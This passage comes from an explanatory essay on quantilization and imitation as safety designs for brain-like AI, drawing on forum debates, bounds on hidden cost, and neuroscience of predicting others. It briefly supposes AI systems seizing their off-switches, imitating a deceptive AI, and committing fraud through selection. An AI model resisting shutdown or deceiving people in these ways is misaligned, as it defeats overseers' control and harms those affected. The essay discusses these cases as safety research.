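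Byrnes suspects that nobody could prove such a regret bound without first solving the alignment problem, which the bound is supposed to avoid. The best algorithms for adding detail to a world model may be ones that are, loosely speaking, trying to understand things, and he expects such algorithms to seize their off-switches by default. An algorithm that pursues its own goals will probably score badly on the programmers' objective unless it is trying to score well. Any proof would therefore need a long section establishing "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned", and Byrnes argues that the regret bound would hardly matter once somebody had proved that lemma.

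Kosoy found this circular, because she couldn't see what the lemma could be except another guarantee about performance. Byrnes then offered a definition for an algorithm that marks some things in its world model as goals and plans to bring them about. Such an algorithm is aligned if the marked things match the objective as closely as anything in the world model does, and continue to do so as the model changes. This condition concerns the agent's goals, whereas performance depends only on its outputs. Kosoy responded by sketching how she would handle intermediate goals. She would arrange the world's states in levels, with higher levels changing more slowly, and treat a whole way of behaving at one level as a single action at the level above. She hopes that an algorithm can learn and control such a system efficiently, and doesn't see where the proof would need a lemma about aligned goals.

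Byrnes and Kosoy did not settle the matter. Byrnes pointed out that nobody has a performance guarantee for the human brain or for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Kosoy answered that such a guarantee might still exist, and that AlphaGo's programmers didn't need to foresee the strategies it would discover. If Kosoy is right, a purposeful search could safely supply the world model that her quantilizer needs. On Byrnes's view, anyone who made the search safe would have little use for the quantilizer, because they could run the search, switch it off and study its world model for concepts new to humanity. Kosoy agreed that this might work, but wasn't sure that people could inspect a superhuman system in that way.

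A designer might try to avoid the dispute by quantilizing thoughts as well as actions. This requires a base distribution of thoughts, which would have to be human thoughts because a quantilizer that started from the agent's own untrained thoughts would gain too little competence. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses partly invented figures to show how much imitation contributes to a language model. The chance that the model produces a correct proof of a difficult theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after it has learned to imitate human text, and 30% after several rounds of reinforcement learning. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that started from the untrained model could raise the chance only to 10⁻⁴⁸. A brain-like agent gets no competence from automatic imitation, so nearly all of its competence has to come from reinforcement learning. Byrnes concludes that mild optimization would keep such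 an agent from getting smarter, even though it keeps a language model from getting dumber during its later training.

### Imitating the thinking as well

Byrnes was more enthusiastic about a design that imitates how people think as well as what they do. The agent would change its world model only in ways a person plausibly might, so its search for new ideas would be human-like.

The agent can observe people's behavior but not their thoughts. Byrnes accepts that it could work out roughly what somebody believes at a given time, since the language model GPT-3 had learned a great deal about how people see the world from what they write. He is less hopeful about the steps by which beliefs change. It takes a lot of data to pin down someone's world model at one moment, so it presumably takes a lot of data before and after a change to pin down the change. But the person keeps thinking while the data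 is collected, and at five thoughts a second, they have 18,000 more thoughts in an hour. People often can't explain how they arrived at an idea, even one they had a few seconds ago.

Kosoy didn't see why this should be especially hard. Almost every real system has parts that nobody can observe, and an AI powerful enough to transform the world would have to deal with them. She also thought the AI only had to predict a person's actions accurately, without matching parts of its model to particular thoughts. That is a good answer for an agent that thinks in its own way and samples only outward actions, but a weaker one for an agent that has to carry out the hidden steps itself. Two accounts of a person's thinking could fit everything that person has ever typed and still lead to different conclusions when the agent used them to think about something new.

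Byrnes suggested two things that might help. The first was to record people's brain activity with a headset, though he doubted this would make much difference. The second was to give the AI the same kind of world model and learning algorithm as a human, so that its guesses about human thinking would start out close to the truth. He thought this might work and considered it technologically very plausible. A brain-like agent would have this advantage from the start.

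If it did work, the agent would understand the world no better than the person it was imitating. To do better, it would have to think faster than a person, or follow several trains of thought in parallel and rank how well they turned out. Byrnes said that the designers could then drop quantilization and argue that the agent was safe because it started out very human-like and never moved far from there. This seems right for an agent that only thinks faster, since it doesn't select anything. But an agent that follows a hundred trains of thought and keeps the best is doing best-of-N sampling, so the cost bound would still limit the harm from each choice.

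### Imitating years of learning

An imitation of human thinking could reach a concept like entropy only if it could also learn for months or years as a person does. Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that standard imitation learning can't produce this ability. This method trains a neural network to predict what its subject will do next, then freezes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned.

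Byrnes gives the example of a network trained to imitate a program that is learning to play the Atari game Breakout. The program starts by playing at random and improves over a million rounds of practice by changing its own weights. The network might become good at predicting the program's next move, but Byrnes denies that it would keep improving after its training stopped, until it played far better than anything it was trained on. Its weights would be frozen, so it would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program until it found the learning algorithm, but a real one can't. Likewise, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he will be after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics),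 but can't imitate how he changes over that month well enough to predict how someone would spend years creating a new field.

The main reply in the comments was that a language model can write notes to itself. It can perform only a limited number of consecutive internal steps for each word, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so in principle a long chain of written reasoning removes the limit. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data, then gives the trained model several textbooks on the subject. Nobody has run the experiment, but he predicts that the model couldn't build on the textbooks. It would approach the text afresh for each word it wrote and find its own notes as unintelligible as the textbooks, whereas a human student's brain changes as she reads. The commenter replied that further training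 might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of processing text.

There is little evidence from existing systems. Another commenter cited a paper in which a network, after watching a second AI learn, seemed to outperform it. Byrnes objected that the network had probably seen the second AI's later, better play during training, and the commenter conceded that he had misread the graph. A third commenter had trained a small network to imitate a standard method of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered 50 steps, and he reported that the network kept learning up to the hundredth. This is a real case of imitated learning continuing past the steps covered in training, but the method it copied needs little more than a running count and average for each machine.

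Some people in the industry expect that language models will soon learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks the problem may be easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. These views are compatible with Byrnes's claim, which is only that continual learning won't come from imitation. Byrnes expects somebody to invent an algorithm that keeps changing the weights as the AI works.

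If that algorithm learns from reward, it may undo the safety that imitation was meant to provide. Byrnes made this point in 2025 to a researcher who hoped to build safe AI by imitation. If a program learns Pac-Man from people who were always kind to the ghosts and then keeps learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

The researcher replied that he meant an AI trained only to imitate people, including how they learn. Its designers would write down a broad family of learning algorithms, and training would select the one that best matched a particular human. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if the family included the human way of learning. The reply is stronger for a brain-like agent than for a language model, because the agent's own learning algorithm would already resemble a person's. But the agent would still have to infer the drives that make the person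 find one idea more interesting than another.

Byrnes asked why, if this were possible, anyone would need a more elaborate plan than running a million imitations of Joe at 100 times human speed to work on AI safety. The researcher answered that the copies might not stay faithful for long enough. At that speed, each would do a thousand years of thinking in ten years, and it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do over that time, since no human has ever lived that long.

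## The case that quantilizing adds little to imitation

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing would achieve little even if the agent had a good human model and could draw any number of plans from it. An agent that draws one plan and carries it out is about as safe and capable as a person. Selecting among many plans makes it more capable only by moving it toward plans that people rarely choose, but the designers trusted the model because of what people usually do.

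### The trade-off between power and safety

Jermyn starts with imitation. An agent that copies a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because hardly anybody does either. As q falls, the agent can draw on a biologist having the best insight of her life, or on a biologist more capable than any who is likely to be alive. It then becomes less safe for two reasons. The limit on the probability ratio loosens, which weakens the cost bound, and very capable people are a riskier group to copy because their actions have larger effects. (Jermyn also worries that a rare sample might imitate a deceptive AI instead of a person.)

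One suggested repair is to skip the top of the ranking and sample from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. For the charity, this would exclude fraud, since all the fraudulent plans score higher than that. But it works only if the designers know that the harm is at the top. Sampling from a band that holds 10% of the probability makes a plan at most 10 times as likely as it is under imitation, wherever the band lies. So if the hidden harm could be anywhere in the ranking, the charity raises less money and gets no better guarantee.

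### Bits and samples

One bit of selection halves the set of possibilities, so keeping the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits. The number of samples needed and the limit on expected hidden cost are both proportional to 1/q, so each additional bit doubles them.

| q | Bits of selection | Samples needed, and limit on hidden cost as a multiple of the human average | Average score, in standard deviations above the human average |
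|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 3.37 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.95 |

The last column assumes that the plans' scores follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, going from 100 samples to a million multiplies the computation and the limit on harm by 10,000 but less than doubles the improvement in score. Selection adds more if a few plans do far better than the rest, as when one letter in a thousand brings in a large bequest. It adds almost nothing if the human model can predict nearly word for word what a fundraiser will write, because the samples will be almost identical.

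Jermyn concludes that developers would probably do better to use bigger models and train them for longer. That comparison is reasonable for language models but less clearly so for a brain-like agent, because a bigger human model predicts people more accurately without making those people more capable.

A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested reducing the computation by training a second model on the selected outputs. The developer would run the selection once, and afterwards the second model would need only one sample per decision. The risk wouldn't fall with the computation, because the second model would still make some plans up to 1/q times as likely as the original model would. Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that the work it predicts from a pretty good biologist gets better over time. If each round kept the best tenth, some outputs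 could be up to 1,000 times as likely after three rounds as they were at the start. Jermyn allowed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden jump from imitating people to imitating an AI. He didn't find this very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

The arithmetic favors quantilizing more when a task has many steps. Quantilizing each week for ten weeks with q = 0.05, as in the clinic example, adds up to about 43 bits of selection but needs only 200 samples. Applying 43 bits to complete ten-week plans would take about 10 trillion samples. Jermyn's calculation for a single choice therefore understates what the design could do over a long project, although the risk also accumulates.

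### A maximizer with a few bits of output

A contributor to LessWrong argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in at most log₂(1/q) bits. The contributor showed that each agent can match the other's score, give or take a constant number of bits.

1. Take the best strategy with a description of n bits. If the base distribution generates strategies from random bits, this strategy has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution therefore contains only strategies that score at least as well, and the quantilizer chooses one of these.
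2. Now take a quantilizer that chooses from the top 2⁻ⁿ. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a numbered list of strategies that fairly represents the base distribution. Some strategy from the top fraction will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can specify it by giving its number, which takes about n bits.

The contributor therefore considered quantilizers a failure, since people at MIRI had already thought about controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were generally not satisfied with that approach.

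According to this argument, selection adds little to imitation. Quantilizing with q = 0.01 is like letting a superintelligence choose one of a fundraiser's hundred drafts but not edit it, so the charity still sends a letter that the fundraiser could have written.

The argument is less convincing about safety, because it assumes that strategies come from random bits. A short description can still be dangerous, for instance if it specifies a program that does harm. Commenters replied that a quantilizer is only as safe or as smart as its base distribution. One gave the example of a humanoid robot that has to make coffee. Nearly all random motor signals would leave it twitching on the floor, so it would need a tiny q to do anything useful. But if people operate the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a robot that learns to imitate them and quantilizes with q = 0.25 will do better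 than they did, using only two bits of selection.

The equivalence also applies only to the two agents' scores. An optimizer that always picks the same entry from a fixed list carries out that plan every time, however rarely people would choose it, so the cost bound doesn't apply. If the human model instead supplies a hundred new drafts for each decision, the bound for best-of-N sampling holds, and a plan that people choose once in a billion times has at most a one in 10 million chance of being picked.

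*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, another forum post, supplies the mathematical connection between the bits and the bound. One of its measures of the distance between the agent's distribution P and the base distribution γ is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio:

D∞(P‖γ) = log₂ max_a [P(a)/γ(a)]

For a quantilizer, this distance is log₂(1/q), which is the number of bits of selection. An agent that maximizes its expected score minus a penalty proportional to this distance is a quantilizer. So the number of bits limits both harm and capability, as long as people have reason to trust the base distribution.

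### Asking for a more capable person

Jermyn also considers using the human model to predict what a good and extremely capable person would do. A single sample could give something close to the best human performance, without drawing and ranking hundreds of plans. This would also raise the chance of a bad outcome. For example, a brilliant biologist might invent something very useful that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Jermyn points out that this danger arises whenever people become more capable, with or without AI.

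Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, treats prompting a language model as a kind of quantilizing, with q equal to the chance that a human would have written the prompt. The same reasoning applies to a description of a person. Let E be the event that a person fits the description, and let p be its probability. Then:

γ(a | E) = γ(a and E) / p ≤ γ(a) / p

If one fundraiser in 1,000 fits the description, the agent's expected hidden cost is at most 1,000 times that of fundraisers in general. If the agent also quantilizes with q = 0.01, the limit rises to 100,000 times. Carey calls the guarantees for language models very weak because people are so unlikely to write any particular prompt.

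This limit may be much too pessimistic. Quantilizing by money raised favors fraud because fraud raises money, but asking for a skilled fundraiser favors fraud only if skilled fundraisers commit it more often than others. If the designers have good evidence that skilled fundraisers are honest, they can use those fundraisers' behavior as the base distribution and apply the cost bound to their average hidden cost. This requires the agent to understand "skilled" as the designers do. If it has learned that people call fundraisers "skilled" for raising a lot of money, its examples will include successful frauds.

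The capability a designer can ask for is also limited. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that when someone requests output beyond what humans are likely to produce, the model may mainly predict output from some other source. For example, a model asked for a fundraiser who raises a billion dollars in a week may no longer predict what a fundraiser would do.

### When selection beats both imitation and maximizing

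The value of selection also depends on what the proxy utility leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the true value of an action as its proxy utility plus an unseen effect. He assumes that the average unseen effect of human behavior is no worse than −k. He finds that whether imitating, quantilizing or maximizing has the best guaranteed value depends on how good or bad an unseen effect can be.

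Quantilizing does best when unseen effects can only be harmful and the proxy utility rises steeply among fairly common actions. Selection has to raise the average proxy utility by more than

k(1/q − 1)

to have a better guarantee than imitation. With the charity's k of $100, that is $900 for q = 0.1 and $9,900 for q = 0.01. Suppose the amounts that plans raise follow a bell curve with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000. The best 10% of plans then raise about $3,500 more than average, so quantilizing with q = 0.1 is worthwhile. The best 1% raise about $5,300 more, which is too little to justify q = 0.01. Maximizing would be best only if the average proxy utility kept rising faster than 1/q as q approached zero, which *When to use quantilization* dismisses as "a really pathological situation".

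Carey extends this result to cases where an unseen benefit is possible but can't exceed some amount c. The guarantee becomes

E_P[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

where E_P[U] is the quantilizer's expected proxy utility. Suppose the company that donor dinners give lonely people is worth at most $50 per plan. At q = 0.01, the charity's guarantee falls from the earlier figure of $30,000 to $25,050. It falls because the human average of −$100 might conceal larger harms that the dinners partly offset, and the agent may multiply those harms while dropping the dinners.

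Quantilizing is never the best choice when harms have a limit but benefits don't. Suppose insurance limits the unseen harm of any plan to $20,000, and the highest-scoring plan raises $80,000. A maximizer is sure to achieve at least $60,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises only $40,000 on average and might still do $20,000 of unseen harm every time, so its guarantee is $20,000. The human average doesn't raise that guarantee, because it might be acceptable only because of large benefits from plans that the quantilizer discards. If the limit on harm were $100,000, the maximizer's guarantee would be −$20,000 and imitation would do best, at $4,900.

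When actions can do unlimited harm and unlimited good, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other agent must choose some action more often than people do and another less often. Suppose human fundraisers hold a dinner 20% of the time and write personal letters 20% of the time, while the agent never holds dinners and writes letters 60% of the time. If each letter does $1 million of unseen harm and each dinner does $1 million of unseen good, the human average is zero and the agent's is −$600,000. The agent's average falls without limit as the $1 million figure grows.

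*When to use quantilization* treats the unlimited case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because an action's effects can spread indefinitely. Jermyn also doubts that useful bounds on the cost exist. The post describes the theoretical safety of imitation as some comfort, but acknowledges that an AI built this way could basically only think faster than people, not better. Quantilizing might still suit some narrower tasks, provided that people express everything important in either the score or their own behavior, and that the AI avoids making very large unseen benefits rarer.

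The result for unlimited effects is strict enough to cover ordinary human choices. A charity that hires a new fundraiser also changes how often it holds dinners, so it loses the guarantee. So does an agent that tries to imitate people using a learned human model, because the model is never exactly right. The theorem shows that no guarantee is available, but it gives little reason to expect that a modest amount of selection would do great harm. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, with mixed results.

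### The comparison with a maximizer

One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than AI systems that don't start from a model of human behavior, "not to make generative models safer". The commenter limited this claim to cases where the human behavior is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. They expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the human behavior was already unsafe.

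This comparison is relevant to a brain-like agent because such an agent doesn't imitate people by default. For the charity, quantilizing with q = 0.01 is far safer than maximizing, but anyone who could build that quantilizer could also build an imitator, which would be safer still. Jermyn's objection is therefore strongest where imitation is already good enough. Imitation raises $5,000 per plan on average, so a charity that needs $20,000 from each plan to stay open has a reason to accept q = 0.1 and up to ten times imitation's hidden cost. If it needed $10 million from each plan, it would need a q so small that the cost bound would offer no real protection.

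## Can the human model be found and sampled?

Imitation and quantilization both begin by sampling plans from the human model, each as often as people would choose it. A brain-like agent could predict people very well without giving its programmers a way to sample plans, because its predictions come from an unlabeled world model and the agent uses them to anticipate events rather than to produce plans.

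### The labeling problem

Byrnes imagines a robot in a kitchen, watching a person cook. The programmers would like the robot to register that the person has decided to soak some lentils. Instead, Patterns 957823, 5672928 and 657192 become active in its world model. The model has patterns for the cook and the lentils, but also for the steam, the noise of the tap and the cook's sneeze. A base distribution should contain only the person's deliberate actions, so somebody has to work out which patterns represent them. Asterisk relates this to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols inside a thinking system connect to things in the world. Byrnes says solving it reliably is not straightforward.

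Even if the programmers found the right patterns, they would need a way to sample from them. They would have to set the world model to a situation that isn't happening, run it forward to the person's next action, and repeat this many times with fresh randomness. In a brain-like agent, imagining a fundraiser at her desk is a thought, and the agent tends to keep the thoughts it values. If learned value affects which imagined fundraisers stay in mind, the samples will be biased toward profitable plans before any ranking begins. The sampling would therefore have to bypass the agent's usual way of choosing thoughts. The agent would also have to translate each sample into an action of its own, because a prediction of how someone's hand will move, as seen from across a room, doesn't specify what the agent should output.

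People seem to do something similar. Byrnes said he can watch someone cook and work out what they are trying to do, and that if he admires them, he starts wanting to do it too. Kosoy replied that this may be an easy case, since both are humans doing fairly normal human things, and that Byrnes might fail with something completely alien. An agent without human drives might likewise fail to work out what people are trying to do.

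Inborn cues could supply some of the labels. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn about hands and eyes. The model starts with a simple detector for one object making another move, and labels the likely mover as a hand. It then learns where people are looking, using an inborn face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to turn toward hands. Programmers could write detectors like these into the fixed part of a brain-like agent. But these cues alone wouldn't separate accidents from choices, because a jar moves both when a hand knocks it over and when a hand picks it up.

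A reward for copying people would not solve the sampling problem either. Young songbirds have a similar reward for copying an older tutor. Asterisk reports that their dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note comes closer to the tutor's song. An agent that maximized its resemblance to a fundraiser would write the most typical letter every time, but a base distribution must also include unusual letters in the right proportions.

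### The keystroke channel

Kosoy's shared keyboard, on which the person and the AI can both type, offers a way around the labeling problem. Each of the person's keystrokes automatically counts as a deliberate action, so nobody has to search the world model for her deliberate actions. Supervised learning, which trains a system on examples paired with the right answers, can then produce the keystroke predictor that Byrnes accepts as compatible with a brain-like agent.

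A keystroke predictor is also easy to sample. If s is the situation and k₁ to kₙ are the keystrokes that make up a letter, the probability of the whole letter is

γ(k₁, …, kₙ | s) = γ(k₁ | s) × γ(k₂ | s, k₁) × … × γ(kₙ | s, k₁, …, kₙ₋₁)

The agent draws the first keystroke from the predictor's probabilities, adds it to the record, draws the second, and continues to the end. A letter of 2,000 characters takes 2,000 draws, and the chance of producing any whole letter is exactly the probability the predictor assigns to it. The agent uses the same keyboard as the human, so it doesn't need to translate the keystrokes into its own actions.

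In exchange, the designers give up much of what made the brain-like agent attractive. The base distribution now comes from a purpose-built predictor instead of the human model that the agent formed by itself. That human model would cover people in every kind of situation the agent had observed, while the channel covers only what they do at a keyboard. It would include a charity's letters and grant applications but not a conversation over dinner. The predictor also needs records of suitable people doing suitable work, which supporters of the combined design had hoped to avoid collecting.

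Designers might recover some of this by letting the predictor read the world model. A circuit like a Thought Assessor could learn which patterns in it tend to precede each keystroke, rather than which precede an inborn signal. It could then use what the agent knows about donors, deadlines and tired fundraisers without anybody finding those patterns by hand. This is only a conjecture. The circuit would learn from moments when somebody really was typing, so it might predict badly when the agent merely imagined the situation.

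The channel labels only keystrokes. Byrnes points out that a designer who also wants to know the person's goals again has to interpret unlabeled patterns. A quantilizer can partly avoid this problem because it needs only a base distribution and a score, and the person can report the score through a second channel. Somebody could still hack the channel, and Kosoy adds that even a perfect way of pointing to the person's brain would not help if somebody had manipulated the person.

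### Which person, and in whose situation?

Once the predictor works, someone has to decide what to ask it, and the wording matters even when the predictor is human. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, note that people may choose differently when asked to choose for someone else, to predict what that person would choose, or to predict what that person should choose. A quantilizer needs a prediction of what the person would do. If the agent instead works out what a fundraiser should do, its own idea of good fundraising affects the base distribution, which is supposed to be independent of that idea.

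The designers must also decide whether the agent should imagine one person or many. Suppose half of all fundraisers promise that every dollar will go to the new clinic, and pay the charity's overheads from a separate fund. The other half make no promise and pay the overheads out of donations. An agent that imagines a new fundraiser at each step will make the promise half the time and break it half of those times, so it will deceive its donors in a quarter of its campaigns, although no fundraiser in the example would. To prevent this, the agent could pick one fundraiser at the start and imagine her at every step, or make each forecast depend on what it has already done.

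The hardest choice is whose situation to describe. If the agent asks what a fundraiser would do in her own office, it is predicting familiar behavior, but it then carries out that behavior under different conditions. A fundraiser who writes 20 letters a day, one in 10,000 of which contains a false claim, sends one false claim every 500 working days. An agent that imitates her perfectly but writes 50,000 letters a day sends five a day. The hidden harm per letter may also rise, because a charity can apologize to one donor more easily than to thousands.

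The agent could instead ask what a fundraiser would do in its own position, with its speed, a hundred copies of herself and access to every donor's file. Nobody has observed such a person, so the human model would have to extrapolate, and the designers would have much less reason to trust the answer. Fundraisers behave as they do partly because they get tired, colleagues see their work and they could lose their jobs. The average hidden cost of what a fundraiser would do without those limits is unknown.

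A safer arrangement would put the agent in the person's situation, with the same files, working pace and supervisor. Kosoy's shared keyboard partly does this. The arrangement would keep the forecast close to the evidence, but the charity would lose most of the benefit of a fast worker.

### How brains predict other people's choices

A designer who wants to use the agent's own human model rather than a keystroke predictor needs to know how that model makes its predictions. According to the simulation hypothesis, people predict others by running their own decision process on the other person's circumstances. If a brain-like agent did the same, its own drives would affect its predictions of people with different drives.

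Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Simulate Others’ Decisions*, scanned the brains of 36 people during two tasks. In the first, participants chose between two images. They could see how much each image would pay but had to learn how often it paid. In the second, they watched another player do the same task and earned a fixed reward for each choice they predicted correctly. (The other player was really a computer program.) The model that best fitted their predictions keeps an estimate p of how likely an image is to pay the other player, and updates it after each round:

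p ← p + η₁(r − p) + η₂e

Here r is 1 if the image paid and 0 if it didn't, and e is the error in predicting the other player's choice, converted to the same scale. η₁ and η₂ set how fast the observer learns from the outcome and from the choice. The first correction matches the one people make when they learn from their own rewards. Its signal appeared in the same region in both tasks, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. The second correction depends on observing the other player's choices, and its signal appeared in other parts of the prefrontal cortex.

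Brain scans alone can't show that a region is necessary for a task, but *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* reports that people with damage to that region had trouble learning from outcomes they only observed. So there is fairly good evidence that people use some of their own machinery for valuing things when they learn about others.

They can still predict people with different tastes. In the study by Suzuki and colleagues, 23 of the 36 participants avoided risk when choosing for themselves, but the group's predictions followed a player who was indifferent to risk. In a further experiment, participants also tracked a player who avoided risk. The second correction lets an observer notice that the other person isn't like them.

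Stuchlý and colleagues tested the simulation hypothesis more directly by changing people's own valuations and checking whether their predictions changed too. Their three online experiments included 731 people, 465 of whom predicted other people's choices. Participants first chose repeatedly between a small sure payoff and a gamble. One group saw mostly attractive gambles and the other mostly poor ones, so that a middling gamble would look worse to the first group and better to the second. Both groups then predicted what somebody else would do with middling gambles. The group used to poor gambles predicted more gambling, whether by an average person or by one described as risk-averse.

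The groups did not differ detectably when they predicted a risk-seeking person. Participants' own willingness to gamble was also related to some of their predictions and not others:

| Person predicted | Correlation with own choices, attractive-gamble group | Correlation with own choices, poor-gamble group |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Risk-averse | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.09 | 0.01 |

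People therefore seem to simulate some people and predict others in a different way. The experiments don't show why. The people described were fictional, so there were no right answers, and participants didn't rate how familiar each person seemed or how similar to themselves.

Even a small amount of simulation could ruin a quantilizer if the agent's values were bad enough. Suppose the charity's agent would always choose fraud, and its forecast gives 99% weight to an accurate record of fundraisers and 1% to what the agent would do in their place. It predicts a fraud rate of about 1.01%, although the true rate is 0.01%. With q = 0.01, the top 1% is all fraud, so the agent commits fraud every time, compared with 1% of the time if its forecast were accurate. The 1% weight is invented, and an agent that watched enough fundraisers should learn to correct it, as Suzuki's participants corrected for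 attitudes to risk.

People born unable to feel pain are perhaps the closest human equivalent to an agent that lacks a common drive. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) found that they knew as much as other people about which situations hurt when given verbal descriptions, and were about as likely to infer pain from facial expressions. But they gave lower and more variable pain ratings to videos of painful events in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, so they had to imagine the reaction themselves.

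Experiments that temporarily dull pain have given conflicting results. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* supports a link between a person's own pain and their response to other people's. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* used a placebo gel to relieve pain in the right hands of 45 people and found no matching drop in their empathy for pictures of injured right hands. The hypnosis paper suggests that people born without pain may rely on deliberate perspective taking to respond to pain in others.

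A brain-like agent with unusual drives might likewise predict an ordinary fundraiser quite well, because it would have seen so much ordinary behavior. It would predict a fundraiser with a hundred copies of herself less reliably, since it would have no record of her reactions and might use its own instead.

The agent also has to leave out of its forecast anything it knows that the human doesn't. If it knows that a certain donor is about to inherit a fortune and the fundraiser doesn't, it shouldn't predict that she will write to him that day. Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues, in *Constructing others’ beliefs from one’s own using medial frontal cortex*, scanned people who had to use private information for their own choices but ignore it when predicting someone else's. The medial frontal cortex appeared to be important for switching between the two. A brain-like agent would need a similar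 ability, especially as it came to know more than the people it was predicting.

A brain's forecast also may not contain the range of possibilities that a quantilizer needs. In *Decision-Making with Predictions of Others' Likely and Unlikely Choices*, Ma, Harasawa and colleagues (2024) analyzed 48 people whose payoffs depended on what another player chose. Participants mostly compared their options by assuming that the other player would make the likelier choice, and only sometimes also considered the unlikely one. The other player had just two options, so the result doesn't show how brains handle thousands of possible plans. But an agent could handle social life quite well with one likely forecast and an occasional alternative, which would leave its programmers with no distribution to sample.

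### Looking for other agents inside a network

Instead of building a channel, designers could try to find the human model with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The usual tool is a linear probe. To train one, researchers record a network's internal activity as a list of numbers h, pair each recording with a known label, and fit weights w and a threshold b so that w·h + b is positive when the label applies. If the probe works on new examples, the network contains the information in an easily readable form.

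Probes can distinguish what a character believes from what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using false-belief stories. In a typical story, somebody moves an object while the main character is away, so the reader knows where it is but the character doesn't. Probes could read the character's belief and the reader's knowledge separately. The overview also cites evidence that these representations affect the models' behavior and become more reliable in larger models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the method to models that process video. It trained a separate probe on every attention head (a small unit that combines information from different parts of the input) and found heads from which a probe could read another agent's beliefs. The videos showed a simple two-dimensional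 grid, so the result may not carry over to a crowded room.

These labels are fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the representation of the reader's point of view stays fairly stable when the prompt changes, but the representation of the character's belief, which a quantilizer depends on, shifts even with changes that shouldn't matter. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) raises a similar concern about whether a label stays valid while a model is in use.

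The evidence from language models also concerns a different task. Knowing where a character believes an object is does not give a distribution over what the character will do next. Language models do produce such distributions, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that they infer and simulate the agents behind a text. But a language model generates text by predicting it, so anyone can sample its forecasts without locating them inside the model. The programmers of a brain-like agent would need a probe to find the forecast and a way to turn it into plans.

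Research on animals comes closer to the brain-like case. Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2019), in *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners*, recorded 205 neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and learning, while two monkeys took turns choosing between objects. The activity of 31 neurons (15%) predicted the partner's choice, the activity of 37 (18%) signaled the recorded monkey's own choice, and only 9 neurons (4%) did both. A classifier trained on the recordings predicted the partner's choices about as well as a mathematical model based on the partner's past choices and rewards. So at least in this small task, researchers could find a monkey's predictions of its partner's choices and tell them apart from its own decisions.

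However, the separation was incomplete. Amygdala neurons that tracked the value of each object used much the same code for both monkeys, which fits the idea that a brain uses its own valuation machinery to work out what others value. In the putamen, a region involved in movement, *Pragmatic representations of self- and others' action in the monkey putamen* found that 22% of action-related neurons responded both when the monkey acted and when the experimenter did. A programmer who extracted the human model from a brain-like agent might therefore also extract some of the agent's own values.

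Artificial agents that learn from reward may develop structures similar to those in brains. *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* trained artificial agents on a cooperation task like one given to mice, and found that the agents developed internal representations reminiscent of those in the mouse brain. This makes it more plausible that methods for finding social information in brains could work on a brain-like AI. The study didn't extract one agent's forecast of another and use it to generate behavior, as a quantilizer would require.

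In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability for brain-like AI. Some learned skills, such as the thousands of small habits of a charismatic salesperson, may be impossible to describe. Careful study of one pattern doesn't scale to millions. The agent keeps learning, so its patterns keep changing. And a company that pauses its AI to study it may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

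The first two reasons apply less to a quantilizer than to a general safety check. Programmers can draw a sales pitch from a model of a salesperson without describing her habits, as long as the model reproduces them. They need to find one input for the situation and one output for the action, but don't need to examine the millions of patterns in between. The other two reasons still apply in full. A probe that picks out the fundraiser's decisions in March may pick out something else by June, so the programmers would have to keep collecting labeled examples to check it. A keystroke channel supplies such examples as long as a person keeps typing, so the predictor can adjust as the world model changes, but only for work that people still do themselves at a keyboard.

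## Does the guarantee survive errors in the human model?

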